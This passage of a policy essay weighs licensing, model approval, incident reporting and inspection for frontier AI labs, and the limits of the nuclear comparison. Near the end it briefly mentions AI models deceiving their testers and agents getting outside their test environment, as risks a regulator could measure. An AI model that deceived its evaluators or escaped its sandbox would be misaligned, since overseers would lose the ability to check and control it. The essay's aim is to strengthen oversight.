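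The case for model approval is strongest when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because only a decision before release would help. The review would also have to consider what other people could do to the model, since anyone with the weights can retrain it. A test of the version the developer intends to publish, with its safeguards in place, would miss much of the danger, so testers would first need to try removing the safeguards.

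None of the options deals well with small developers. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also cover many harmless companies. A more promising approach would be to require developers of any size to report any of a few specified dangerous abilities they find in their models. To avoid punishing developers for testing, the government could waive fines for those that report promptly and withhold the model, much as the FAA does for airlines that disclose violations. A reporting rule would do nothing about developers that never test their models or that intend to misuse them.

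A license for large labs, combined with a veto over the release of powerful models' weights, would cover the first three cases better than the license or the veto alone. It would still depend on the lab's security to prevent theft, and it would not cover the small developer.

### Who would do the work

Any of these schemes needs a regulator that can judge what a lab tells it. Most experts in machine learning work in industry or universities, and Smith argues that an AI licensing agency would need its own technical staff, enough computing power to run experiments and authority to act quickly. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI oversight with banking, which had more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022. Even an experienced regulator may not get the evidence it was promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled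 only 26 of 85 promises to carry out further studies.

Inspecting labs would probably require fewer people than approving every model. The NRC usually stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear site. If there are still five to ten frontier developers, the same minimum would require 10 to 20 inspectors. They would need specialists to support them, but a government could assemble such a team much sooner than it could build an agency able to review hundreds of models and updates.

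New York is starting small. Its new oversight office will work with an evaluation center at Binghamton University to review the safety frameworks that large developers submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The center has $55 million in donations and other capital. Toner and Fist also recommend starting small, with registration and information sharing, so that a regulator can build expertise before it has to grant licenses. This is sensible if the serious dangers are still some way off, but the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that inspectors should visit labs while the regulator is still learning.

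### Licenses and competition

A license can protect the companies that already have one. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues this in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He says that radio licenses kept competitors out and gave their holders political power, which they used to weaken their public duties. He also compares freely available AI models to pirate radio stations, which operate without permission because the equipment is cheap.

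A license for AI labs could be open to any company that meets the standard, as an airline certificate is. A radio license has to exclude others because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the comparison with radio overstates the problem of exclusion.

Compliance would still cost small companies more relative to their size. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. A high spending threshold protects small companies from this burden but leaves them without oversight. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may depend on an industry having few companies, because the regulator can then see what each is doing. Encouraging more competition in AI may therefore make oversight harder, but if a few labs dominate, the government may find them too important to stop.

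### Where the nuclear comparison stops

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The same differences come up repeatedly in these works: AI is software, it develops very quickly, private companies lead the work, monitoring it is difficult, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Nuclear power also has no close parallel to releasing a trained model's weights, as one of the works points out, because a utility can't publish a working reactor for anyone to copy.

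Hatz argues that the comparison is useful anyway, partly because it can show what won't work for AI. In her review, the studies of domestic safety rules were more optimistic than the rest. They favor independent oversight, incident reporting and "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks are below a preset limit.

The last idea is the hardest to apply to AI. Nuclear risk estimates use known failure rates for parts such as pumps, and the estimate for Davis-Besse still left out the corrosion. Nobody has comparable rates for how often an AI model deceives its testers or helps someone build a weapon. A regulator that demanded a single estimate of overall risk might get a precise number based mostly on guesses. It could instead set limits on things it can check, such as how quickly a lab detects an agent outside its test environment and cuts off the agent's access.
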